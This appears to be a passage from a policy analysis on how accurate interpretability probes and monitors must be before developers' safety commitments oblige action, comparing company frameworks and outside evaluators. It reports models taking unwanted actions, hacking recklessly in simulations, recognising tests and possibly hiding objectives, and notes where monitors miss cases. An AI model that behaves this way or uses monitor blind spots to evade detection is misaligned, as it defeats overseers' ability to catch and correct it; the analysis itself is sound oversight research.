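| No signal | 40 | 90 | 31% |
| Sham signal | 45 | 225 | 17% |
| Real signal | 60 | 225 | 21% |

Teams with the real signal catch 20 more faulty models than teams with no signal, an increase of half. They also flag 135 more sound models, and the sham group's results show that this comes from having extra material to interpret. If a flag leads to another week of testing, the additional catches are probably worth it. If a flag leads to withdrawal, the developer loses 135 more sound models to catch those 20 faulty ones, and it would do better not to give its auditors the signal. A trial that reported only the number of faulty models caught would favor using the signal in both cases.

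To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60%, the organisers would need about 97 audits of faulty models in each group. For a rise like the one in *AuditBench*, from 40.2% to 46.9%, they would need about 860 in each group. Human teams can't do that many, and they can't audit the same model twice once they know the answer. AI agents can do both, so the organisers could use agents to detect small differences and a smaller number of human teams to check that large differences hold for people.

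The trial should also continue after the recommendation. If a team advises retraining, the third party should retrain the model and test it in situations not used in the training, because a weaker signal could mean either that the fault is fixed or that it is hidden. Some of the faults should be ones that nobody planted, since the tools may succeed because planting leaves traces. Developers already have suitable models among their discarded training versions, such as an early version of Opus 4.6 that answered in Russian. They know what went wrong with it and why, but an outside team might not.

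## What do current commitments say about internal evidence?

The invented company with the overnight agent promised to withdraw any model that showed evidence of misalignment. The safety policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had in force in December 2026 contain no closely comparable promise. Their requirements mostly begin when a model becomes able to do something dangerous, regardless of its activations.

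### What sets off a duty

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company describes as voluntary, was last updated on July 8. Its misalignment threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for acting alone and for subterfuge. Together, these traits must make it plausible that the systems could commit sabotage that substantially and irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Whether a model crosses this threshold depends on its skill and access, not on whether it is loyal or scheming.

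Past the threshold, a developer should make "a strong argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage". Anthropic expects the argument to combine limits on what models can reach, tests of whether they could sabotage anything unnoticed, monitoring, and evidence that they lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage users. A probe or an autoencoder could supply some of the evidence about propensity, but the policy doesn't mention either. These are recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them unilaterally. It does firmly commit to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

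Anthropic's policy mentions interpretability once, in the plans for models that can automate AI research. Anthropic says it will carry out alignment assessments that "meaningfully" incorporate interpretability. The policy doesn't specify how accurate a method must be or which findings would count against a release. In the same part, Anthropic warns that such models might manipulate the evidence people use to judge them. That risk is a good reason to look inside a model, but Anthropic asks only for very high standards of evidence and careful analysis.

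Older versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had firmer triggers. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the first version, from 2023, committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before models reached the next level of capability. In early February 2026, the policy still required an "affirmative case" about misalignment once a model crossed one of the thresholds for AI research. Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed it, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy. Its remaining commitments to delay depend on its rivals, for example on clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

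Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether an argument is good enough. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must also approve if the argument relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose. Outside review is compulsory only if the Trust requests it, or if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers can't assess its conclusions.

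OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also starts from capability, rating models as High or Critical in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High rating in cybersecurity obliges OpenAI to have safeguards against misalignment before it uses the model internally on a large scale. One clause, which comes closer to the overnight case, concerns a model's "ability and propensity" to undermine its safeguards, for example by deceiving people or colluding with the models that oversee it. If OpenAI discovers either in a model with a High rating, its case for the safeguards must still hold given that finding. The framework doesn't specify how OpenAI has to make the discovery, so a reading from activations could in principle count. OpenAI would then have to produce a more demanding safety document, but it could keep the model.

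Elsewhere, the framework treats interpretability as a remedy for misalignment. Its examples of safeguards include "steering or interpretability to control misaligned behaviors". To check whether a model is aligned, it suggests behavioural evidence, such as scenarios designed to provoke deception, user reports and inspection of past use.

OpenAI's framework goes further on monitors than any of the other policies. It suggests letting testers train a deliberately hostile agent and checking that the monitors catch its harmful behaviour "with a high recall rate" (recall is another word for sensitivity). If a monitor's alarms don't block the agent automatically, OpenAI would want studies showing that staff understand the alarms and act on them before significant harm occurs. These checks would test clinical validity and part of clinical utility, but OpenAI presents them only as examples. For misaligned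 models it names only recall, and a monitor that flagged everything would have perfect recall. For monitors of malicious users, it also names precision (the positive predictive value).

OpenAI's leaders appoint the members of its Safety Advisory Group, which advises on whether safeguards are sufficient. The chief executive or a delegate decides, with or without the group's advice. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. These judgments are hard to check from outside. In July 2026, after OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 High for cybersecurity, some experts doubted whether it had properly put the required misalignment safeguards in place, Fortune (2026) reported.

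In its September 2025 framework, Google DeepMind called its misalignment levels exploratory and set no explicit criteria for acceptable risk at those levels. The current version of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, deals with misalignment alongside models' ability to do machine-learning research. It adds a level for stealth and situational awareness, roughly the ability to slip past oversight and to work out one's own circumstances. A probe for deceptive intent wouldn't measure either ability. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, calls the new governance section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

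The European Union's code is the only one of the four texts with an outside enforcer. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists loss of control as one of four risks that developers must always assess. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that a developer estimates each risk's likelihood and severity, decides whether the level is acceptable, and repeats the process with more safeguards until it is. The duty to act therefore starts when the developer itself judges that a risk is too high.

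The code also requires evaluations of models to be reproducible and valid, both in the test setting and as a guide to behaviour outside it. This is close to requiring analytical and clinical validity, though a monitor's reading during ordinary use may not count as an evaluation. Signing is optional, but developers who don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's powers to demand information, get access to models and order recalls were due to start on August 2, 2026.

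Anthropic and OpenAI keep their legal obligations in separate documents from their voluntary policies. Anthropic says it handles laws such as California's SB 53 outside its scaling policy. OpenAI's 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* has a risk tier for loss of control and applies parts of the Preparedness Framework to specific regulations. A company can rewrite its voluntary policy when it likes, as Anthropic did five times between February and July 2026.

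### How developers use internal evidence

Anthropic uses far more internal evidence than its policy requires. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) says that interpretability has become an important part of its alignment assessments and that all its recent system cards include interpretability evidence. Anthropic used interpretability in this way before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

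Anthropic also came close to setting a standard for that evidence in a roadmap goal from February 2026, which had a deadline of October 1 and is preserved in *Previous goals* (2026). The company said it would aim to use interpretability in a way that gave a meaningful signal beyond what behavioural methods provide. It also said it would thoroughly test its arguments about alignment, probably by running its assessments on models trained to be misaligned. It had only moderate confidence of meeting the interpretability parts of the goal, but high confidence of meeting the rest.

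On October 19, Anthropic retired the goal. It said it had tested its arguments on model organisms, though less extensively than intended, and that it was reconsidering which goals work best for alignment. The scaling policy still lists the assessments, but in a column that only summarises plans from other documents.

In the same update, Anthropic said it had also been checking samples of its training data for conflicts with the principles it wants Claude to follow. The check found nothing that existing reviews hadn't already caught, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. It published no such comparison for interpretability, so an outsider can't tell whether internal evidence finds problems that other reviews miss.

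Anthropic's releases probably don't depend on that evidence, partly because of timing. The company warned in the retired goal that interpretability work on a new frontier model might not be finished by the release date. For internal use, the Responsible Scaling Officer could allow a temporary deployment before the audit was complete, and usually would. Interpretability is also only one part of the alignment assessment, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) supports its argument about sabotage with that assessment, experience of earlier models, and an analysis of what training rewards.

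OpenAI has gone further in attaching consequences to activation readings. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes layered monitoring that starts with activation classifiers, which run at every token the model produces. Automated investigators then examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff from three teams, who have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

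This reverses the usual burden of proof, because doubt leads to a pause. That is reasonable, since a pause is much less disruptive than withdrawing a model. But the classifiers can't trigger a pause alone. An investigator first reads the agent's actions, so the evidence is largely behavioural by the time anyone is paged. The classifiers' misses matter more than their false alarms, because the investigators may never look at activity that the classifiers don't flag. False alarms still use up resources, and at a false positive rate of one in a million per token, a classifier could flag up to a tenth of innocent runs of 100,000 tokens. OpenAI estimates that the whole system uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors, but its announcement gave no error rates for the classifiers.

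The big decisions of 2026 were based on evidence other than model internals. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early signs that its Astra model might be Critical for cybersecurity. The incident is evidence about behaviour, and the early signs are evidence about capability. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold until smaller runs gave "more evidence of alignment", without saying what evidence would be enough. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", but in the remark, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, he didn't say how the company knew.

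In another case, OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks because the model had taken unwanted actions. Before resuming use, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which it had misbehaved, this time with new monitoring. The monitors caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. This was a fair test of sensitivity on real cases, but a replay of known misbehaviour can't give a false positive rate, and OpenAI had designed the new safeguards after studying failures like these.

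In September, OpenAI called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration. The framework for them was still being written.

### Who can check from outside

An outsider who sees only a finished model can't judge a monitor's record, which depends on how the company uses the monitor. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues more broadly that some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release, and that many depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment.

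Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of the nonprofit evaluator METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. People with that access could in principle ask for the classifiers' scores, the labels behind them and the cases the classifiers missed.

OpenAI's arrangement is more limited. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, to examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for attempts by models to subvert control. One of the pilot's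 four subjects is whether reasoning relevant to subversion would be detectable, a question about the sensitivity of monitoring. Apollo also has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. This is a study of clinical validity by people who didn't build the tests, but it covers evaluations in general rather than activation readings in particular.

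NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the four groups were credible and their subjects worthwhile, but agreed that the pilot fell short of the pledge. A short review also goes out of date quickly, because a probe that passed in November may need a new threshold after the next update.

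OpenAI presents the pilot as part of its commitments under the White House accord of September 2026, which the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) describes as voluntary in *What's In A Name?* Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). The minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027. Auditors have no common standard to apply until then, and even those standards may not cover the accuracy of a misalignment detector.

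### The tier each arrangement demands

On these texts, a developer could rely on an internal signal that nobody has validated, or ignore one that somebody has.

| Arrangement | Tier demanded of an internal signal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy | None | It plans to use interpretability but sets no standard for it |
| Anthropic's retired goal | Clinical validity on planted faults, and value beyond behavioural tests | It was an aim, and it lapsed in October 2026 |
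| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | None for evidence about a model; clinical validity and part of clinical utility for monitors | The demands on monitors are illustrations |
| OpenAI's activation classifiers | None made public | A flag only starts an investigation |
| Google DeepMind's framework | None | Its levels describe abilities |
| EU code | Analytical and clinical validity, if the reading counts as an evaluation | The developer judges first, and the Commission can ask questions |
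| Embedded assessors | Whatever they choose to examine within their scope | They report, and the company decides |
| White House accord | None yet | Minimum standards are due in January 2027 |

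## Which tier should a binding commitment require?

No one has settled how good an internal signal must be before any of these arrangements requires a developer to act on it. A single standard wouldn't suit every duty, because a company needs much more confidence to withdraw a model than to read a transcript. How much more depends on the burden of the action and the harm it would prevent.

### When acting on an alarm pays

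Let *p* be the chance that a run or a model is misaligned, given that the alarm has gone off. Let *L* be the loss if it is misaligned and nobody acts, *e* the share of that loss that the action averts, and *C* the cost of the action, which the developer pays whether or not the alarm is right. The action saves *p* × *e* × *L* on average, so it pays when

*p* > *C* ÷ (*e* × *L*)

This is a more detailed form of the earlier rule about the share of correct alarms. In that rule, *B* is the net benefit of acting on a correct alarm. It equals *e* × *L* − *C*, so *B* + *C* equals *e* × *L*.

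The two validity tiers determine *p*. Clinical validation gives the sensitivity and the false positive rate, which yield *p* when combined with an estimate of how common misalignment is. Analytical validity gives reason to believe that those error rates still hold for a particular alarm, with its model version and transcript length. Clinical utility determines *e*. *C* and *L* come from outside the tiers because they depend on the company's business and on what the model could damage.

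Suppose the action costs 1 and the loss would be 100. If the action averts half the loss, *p* has to exceed 2%. If it averts only 5%, *p* has to exceed 20%. Retraining that removes a fault might resemble the first action, and switching to an older model with most of the same faults might resemble the second. In the earlier example, where one run in a thousand was misaligned, about 2.8% of alarms were correct on the more favourable count. That is enough to justify the first action but far too little for the second, even though the detector is the same. With this detector, an action is worth taking only if it averts at least 36% of the loss.

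In that example, the probe raises 2,055 alarms in 100,000 runs, and 57 of them are correct. Acting on every alarm costs 2,055. An action that averts half the loss saves 2,850, for a net gain of 795. An action that averts 5% saves 285, for a net loss of 1,770. A company and its critics could therefore agree on everything about the probe and still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about *e*.

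The probe misses 43 of the 100 misaligned runs, so a run that sets off no alarm still has a 0.04% chance of being misaligned. If an action averts half the loss and costs less than about 0.02% of the loss, the company should take it on every run, with or without an alarm. If it costs more than about 1.4% of the loss, the company shouldn't take it even after an alarm. The probe affects the decision only when the cost is between these two thresholds.

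People may disagree about *L* by several orders of magnitude. Someone who thinks the model could help cause a global catastrophe might put *L* at 1,000,000 instead of 100. An action that costs 1 and averts 5% of the loss would then be worth taking at any *p* above 0.002%. Even in runs without an alarm, *p* is higher than that, so the company should act whatever the probe shows. A very large *L* therefore supports taking precautions without waiting for a signal, rather than accepting a poor signal as the trigger.

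### Settling for analytical validity

A binding commitment needs a condition that both sides can check, and analytical validity provides one. For example, an outside engineer can use saved activations to recompute whether a given probe's score on a given version of the model exceeded a set threshold. The two sides don't have to agree on what misalignment is or wait for a reference standard that may never arrive. If the duty is light, such as saving the records and having a person read the run, it can be justified even when *p* is very small. With a burden of 0.05, a loss of 100 and an action that averts half of that loss, the duty is justified once *p* exceeds 0.1%.

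But 0.1% is also the base rate in the example. If a probe gave perfectly repeatable readings of something unrelated to misalignment, the runs it flagged would be no more likely than average to contain misconduct, and the company could do just as well by reading runs at random. So even the least demanding duty needs a little evidence of clinical validity, showing that flagged runs contain more misconduct than randomly chosen ones.

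Reviewers could easily test this by reading 200 flagged runs and 200 random ones without knowing which were which. If the probe works as it does in the example, the flagged runs should contain five or six misaligned ones and the random runs probably none. The comparison would miss any misalignment that reviewers can't recognise, but it would show whether reading flagged runs is a better use of their time than reading random ones.

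A poor signal can also mislead the people who investigate it. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, the study that gave auditors evidence from the wrong case, human reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5. Reports based on internal evidence scored 3.25 for how well the text under audit supported their claims, while reports based on ordinary evidence scored 4.52. Reports based on both scored 4.50, and reviewers found them slightly more useful than reports based on ordinary evidence alone.

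When the auditor received internal evidence from the wrong case, 39 of 60 reports were mostly right about the text but seriously misused the irrelevant evidence. Only 3 of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak. The auditor was a small language model interpreting policy documents, so human investigators might do better. Still, a clause that requires an investigation should probably require investigators to examine the model's behavior as well as the probe's output.

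### Asking for clinical validity

The company in the overnight case had promised to withdraw a model if there was evidence that it was misaligned. That promise depends on whether the model is misaligned, and clinical validity is the tier that connects a reading to that fact. The parties should have weighed the costs and benefits of withdrawal when they drafted the promise. Critical illness insurance works the same way, since the insurer must pay on diagnosis even if the money won't cure the patient. If a developer could reopen the question of benefit after every alarm, its commitment would hardly bind it.

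The drafters still need to write a probability threshold into the commitment. The decision rule might call for action at 2% or at 20%, and neither "evidence of misalignment" nor "if the model is misaligned" matches it. An alarm that raises the chance of misalignment from 0.1% to 2.8% is evidence of misalignment, so the first wording, read literally, would require the company to withdraw the model. Under the second, a civil court would usually ask whether misalignment is more likely than not, which means a *p* above 50%.

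Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose thresholds of this kind in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They argue that no amount of good behaviour in tests can establish that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that hides one during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one. They don't think interpretability is mature enough to fill this gap alone, and they suggest a voluntary pilot.

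In the pilot, a developer would make a claim that an outside verifier could check on cases the developer hadn't seen. The pilot's example is a claim that a model reliably refuses to give detailed help with bioweapons. The developer would support the claim with a linear probe, a comparison of the model before and after safety training, and an experiment that changes parts of the model's processing to find out which ones the behaviour depends on. An independent body would set minimum standards, including an AUROC of 0.95 for the probe, which the developer and verifier could tighten but not relax.

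Not letting the developer set the minimum is a good idea, but AUROC is the wrong measure for an alarm. The *AgentDecept* probe would pass easily, even though only 2.8% of its alarms were correct in the example. A commitment should set a minimum sensitivity at a stated false positive rate, with both measured per run. Seth and Sankarapu took their minimum from a study whose probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses at a 1% false positive rate. If one run in a thousand is misaligned and those rates held for whole runs, about 9% of the alarms would be correct. That would justify the action that averts half the loss, but not the one that averts 5%.

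The rates might not hold for other kinds of cases anyway. Cooney and colleagues found that detectors which did well on prompted lies did much worse on lies that training had instilled, and nobody has a large set of confirmed cases that researchers did not induce. Without that reference standard, the developer can meet a strict demand for clinical validity only for the kinds of misalignment that researchers already know how to recognise.

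An accurate diagnosis can also lead to a useless or harmful action, as it did in neuroblastoma screening. If engineers replace a misaligned model with an older one that has the same fault, *e* is zero, and no value of *p* makes the withdrawal worthwhile.

### Asking for utility

Insurers and guideline panels ask whether a test leaves patients better off. Because a commitment exists to make AI safer, it seems natural to hold its trigger to the same standard. That standard would have exposed the problem with the older model. It would also stop a developer from meeting its obligations with an impressive detector whose alarms change nothing.

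However, utility is very hard to prove in advance. Nobody can learn what share of the loss an action averts until somebody takes the action, so a developer that waits for proof before acting will never produce it. The outcomes that matter most are also too rare to study in a trial of realistic size. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe each year, and acting on the signal halves it. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 47,000 developer-years in each group, and would have to let catastrophes happen in order to count them.

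EGAPP's chain of evidence partly solves this problem, because each link can be tested on lesser harms. The links would be that the signal tracks misconduct, that the company responds to the signal, and that the response reduces misconduct. Some data for the last link already exist. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 60% less often than Mythos 5. If an alarm had led a company to replace Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1, the switch would have averted roughly that share of the harm in the exercise.

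That 60% was measured on a proxy. The models treated at least part of the exercise as fake, and a fall in reckless hacking may be no guide to the chance of deliberate sabotage. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the Google DeepMind team's plan to validate its tools on proxy tasks, objects that the plan includes no way to detect when a proxy stops tracking the real goal. The same objection applies to a chain of evidence about alarms, as it did to the evidence behind neuroblastoma screening.

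A provisional obligation, like Medicare's conditional coverage of warfarin testing, is another partial answer. A developer could accept a duty for a fixed period and record what happens after each alarm. The period could end when the evidence reaches an agreed point. For example, if investigators examined 14 alarms in a row and found nothing, *p* would probably be below 20%. They would need 149 in a row to conclude that *p* is below 2%. (In both cases, a higher *p* would produce such a run less than 5% of the time.) The duty to withdraw a model could lapse after the run of 14, while less burdensome duties continued.

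Investigators may miss well-hidden misconduct, so a count of alarms where they found nothing can only show that the alarms don't lead to anything people can recognise. A provisional duty may also disappear before it produces any data. Anthropic chose to let its interpretability goal lapse in October 2026.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange in which the critic Nathan Calvin listed the loss of unilateral commitments to slow or stop among Anthropic's failings, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. His defense has some merit, because a developer could bind itself to a detector that later proves useless. But a developer can make a binding commitment and keep that flexibility if an outside body decides when the evidence justifies releasing it.

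The decision rule and these objections point to different requirements for different duties.

| Duty when the alarm goes off | What the developer should have to show first |
|---|---|
| Save the records and read the run | Analytical validity, and more misconduct in flagged runs than in random ones |
| Pause the run or limit the agent's access until a review is complete | Clinical validity at the alarm threshold, on runs as long as the real ones |
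| Retrain or withdraw the model | Clinical validity for the model as a whole, some behaviour that confirms the reading, and linked evidence that the replacement will be safer |

The duties can be sequential. Suppose a reviewer who reads flagged runs recognises 90% of the misaligned ones and correctly dismisses 90% of the others. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the probe's, *p* rises from 2.8% to 20.4% for the runs the reviewer still considers misaligned. That is just enough to justify the action that averts only 5% of the loss. A signal too weak to justify an expensive action can therefore lead to a review that does justify it, provided the review is actually done.

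### Whether internal evidence can move anyone

The last row of the table requires confirming behaviour partly because of an argument Ryan Greenblatt made in Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* (April 2025). Greenblatt imagines a method that reads a model's internals and reports that a proposed action would have terrible consequences and is unlikely to be an accident. Even if the method had excellent theoretical and experimental support, Greenblatt doubts that people would do anything drastic if they still couldn't see, after an explanation, how the action would cause harm. Greenblatt thinks evidence that leads to strong action has to rest at some point on behaviour that many people can understand.

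Internal evidence could still lead investigators to an input on which the model does something plainly bad. They would have to avoid searching too hard, because with enough effort they might make any model look misaligned. Internal evidence could also support one explanation of behaviour that people have already seen, such as an attempt to sabotage research. Anthropic's interpretability team now does a lot of work of this kind, and Lindsey notes that its investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

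Greenblatt also suggests that internal evidence might trigger well-enforced commitments made in advance, or even a legally binding contract, which would in effect be a bet between people who are more and less worried about misalignment. Nobody would then need to persuade a reluctant executive after an alarm, because the executive would have already agreed what the alarm means. The persuading would happen earlier, when the parties choose the detector and the threshold.

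A binding commitment only works if both sides accept the odds that it will be triggered. A developer that is sure its model is sound will sign if it expects never to have to take the agreed action, but a false alarm could still require it to. If a test of the whole model has a 1% chance of a false positive each quarter, a sound model has about an 11% chance of triggering the contract within three years. The more expensive the agreed action, the lower the false positive rate the developer will want to see before signing. The parties therefore still have to settle the argument about clinical validity, but a contract makes them do so earlier, when the developer has less to lose.

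Some readers thought Greenblatt too pessimistic. In the discussion of *To be legible*, one wrote that if a deception probe worked well, its firing would prompt further work that would either produce evidence anyone could understand or expose a false alarm. Francesca Gomez noted that doctors sometimes treat patients who have no outward symptoms because of a pattern in an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. They do so because experience has linked such patterns to later illness. Gomez thought people might likewise come to act on a probe alone if researchers first established a strong link between it and visible misconduct.

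Gomez's comparison describes well what clinical validity could achieve, but it depends on a record of confirmed cases that developers don't have. Gomez was only mildly optimistic that researchers would find such a link, and added that decision-makers who didn't want to detect misalignment could easily dismiss an internal signal. Greenblatt accepted that a good record would make later readings more convincing, but perhaps not by much unless it involved many cases in models that people actually use. Another reader complained that the original argument was mostly a guess about how people react, and wanted evidence from past campaigns, such as those on tobacco or ozone-depleting gases. That complaint seems fair, because Greenblatt's claim is plausible but untested.

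Neel Nanda once thought interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards for superintelligent systems, but no longer does. The tools miss things, and there is no ground truth to check their readings against. Many of a model's habits may also lie in a messy remainder that the tools don't explain. Nanda doesn't think behavioural methods are reliable enough either, and objects to holding them to a standard that interpretability can't meet. Nanda is less sure how far these doubts will hold once AI systems do much of the research, which looks closer in late 2026 than it did when Nanda raised the possibility.

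Nanda sees interpretability as one of several imperfect defences, and it helps if its mistakes differ from those of the others. Suppose a monitor that reads text misses 40% of misaligned runs and a probe misses 43%. If their misses are independent, only 17% of the runs escape both. If the probe misses every run that the text monitor misses, the pair still misses 40%. A commitment could therefore be based on what a probe adds to the existing monitors, which a developer can measure by testing them on the same runs. Requiring the probe to be reliable on its own would rule out nearly every method, including the behavioural ones.

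In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) accept that internal evidence is valuable but oppose making it the decisive test for whether an organisation may use an AI system. They argue that society has long trusted experts whose thinking it can't inspect. Hospitals and regulators let surgeons operate without a theory of their cognition, relying instead on examinations, supervised practice, monitoring, liability and the power to revoke a licence. The paper proposes six comparable requirements for each use of an AI system, and failing any one of them blocks the use. One is that the organisation sets out in advance what would make it restrict or withdraw the system, who decides, and how quickly.

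The paper supports its case with the triage experiment by Basu and colleagues, which it describes as showing a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model represented internally and what it did. The figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it matches the difference between the probe's AUROC and the share of hazards that the model flagged, which are different kinds of measurement. The general point that understanding a fault doesn't give anyone the power to correct it still holds, and it concerns *e*.

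The comparison with surgeons is less convincing for hidden misalignment. Examinations and supervised practice are useful because a surgeon who operates well under observation will probably operate well later. But Konrad and colleagues themselves cite a finding that Gemini 2.5 Pro could distinguish tests from real use with an AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.83, against 0.92 for people. They concede that inspecting internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect a deceptive objective, and deny only that this makes it sufficient for every use. Their objection therefore applies mainly to commitments to release a model because its internals look good.

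One part of their scheme would also improve commitments about alarms. Konrad and colleagues want permission to be granted for a particular use rather than for a model in general, because a model's abilities vary so much between similar tasks. A company could then respond to alarms in coding runs by ending the model's access to the company's code but still let it summarise documents. The narrower action is less disruptive, so a smaller *p* would justify it, but it may also avert less of the loss if the fault isn't confined to coding.

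### Excuses and reassurances

A demanding standard can give an AI developer an excuse to do nothing. In medicine, the company that makes a test wants it accepted, so a demand for evidence gives it a reason to run studies. An AI developer has the opposite incentive, because its commitment binds only once the signal passes. If the commitment requires proof of utility and sets no deadline, the developer can avoid being bound by never running the trial. The wait could also be long. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reported a 2025 projection that reliably understanding models' internals could take 5 to 10 years. Developers had promised little in the meantime. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies on whether they would halt development if their controls proved inadequate,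 and eight received 25% or less. A commitment can address this by setting a date for validation and a default that applies if the developer misses it, such as tighter limits on what its agents can reach.

A signal that clears a model also has to meet a different standard. An alarm is useful if a fair share of the flagged cases are real, but a clearance is useful only if the test would have caught the fault. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model misbehaves in a particular kind of run, and a probe with the *AgentDecept* rates doesn't flag it. The chance falls only to about 10%, because the probe misses 43% of such cases. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic claims that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", based on four arguments that it rates individually as making such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them is reasonable if they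 wouldn't all fail for the same reason, but Anthropic lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A probe that finds nothing could add a fifth argument, but developers should expect the standard for clearance to be harder to meet. Nanda is similarly more hopeful about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment than about using it to prove its absence.

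### Who should run the validation?

A developer that owns both the model and the detector makes nearly all the choices that determine whether the detector passes, including which lies go into the test set, which runs count as innocent, which trusted model provides the comparison, and where to set the threshold. It can get a convenient result without cheating. Lowering the *AgentDecept* probe's false positive rate from 2% to 1% would look like extra care, but the probe would then miss two thirds of the cases it had caught. The developer also benefits from an insensitive probe because it triggers fewer duties and provides more clean results to cite.

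An outside body should therefore control the parts that are easiest to manipulate. It could hold a sealed set of cases, settle their labels before anyone reads the activations, and choose the threshold. The developer would still do most of the analytical work, such as checking that readings repeat and building lookalike examples, because this requires constant access to the model, but the outside body could check a sample of it. Seth and Sankarapu's pilot adds a fixed compute budget, so that neither side can keep running tests until it gets the answer it wants, and requires the verifier to publish the result whether or not the developer's evidence held up. They also warn that a developer could train a model to satisfy the probe without making it any safer, which is a reason to keep replacing the sealed cases.

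They would run the test inside a secure computing environment, so that the verifier never sees the model's weights. This seems feasible for probes on models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. They say current secure environments can't run some of the tests on models above about 400 billion parameters without prohibitive cost. So outsiders probably have to work inside the company to test the largest models.

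Those arrangements have begun, with restrictions that matter for validation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example, though it concerns how quickly AI is accelerating research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Readers therefore can't check the reasoning behind the conclusions. Similar redactions would be a serious loss in a report on a detector, because an outsider can't judge a claimed false positive rate without knowing what the innocent cases were.

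Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research can publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. These limits would matter most for utility, because estimating what share of the harm the company's responses avert requires knowing what staff did after each alarm, including the alarms they decided to ignore.

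OpenAI has asked METR to look for misaligned behaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run. Such work could produce an independent estimate of sensitivity, but only for failures that METR can recognise by other means.

Goodfire has the most relevant expertise in model internals of any of the assessors, but its role is the least independent. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire also sells the kind of tool that a validator would have to judge. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which may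 count in favour of its independence.

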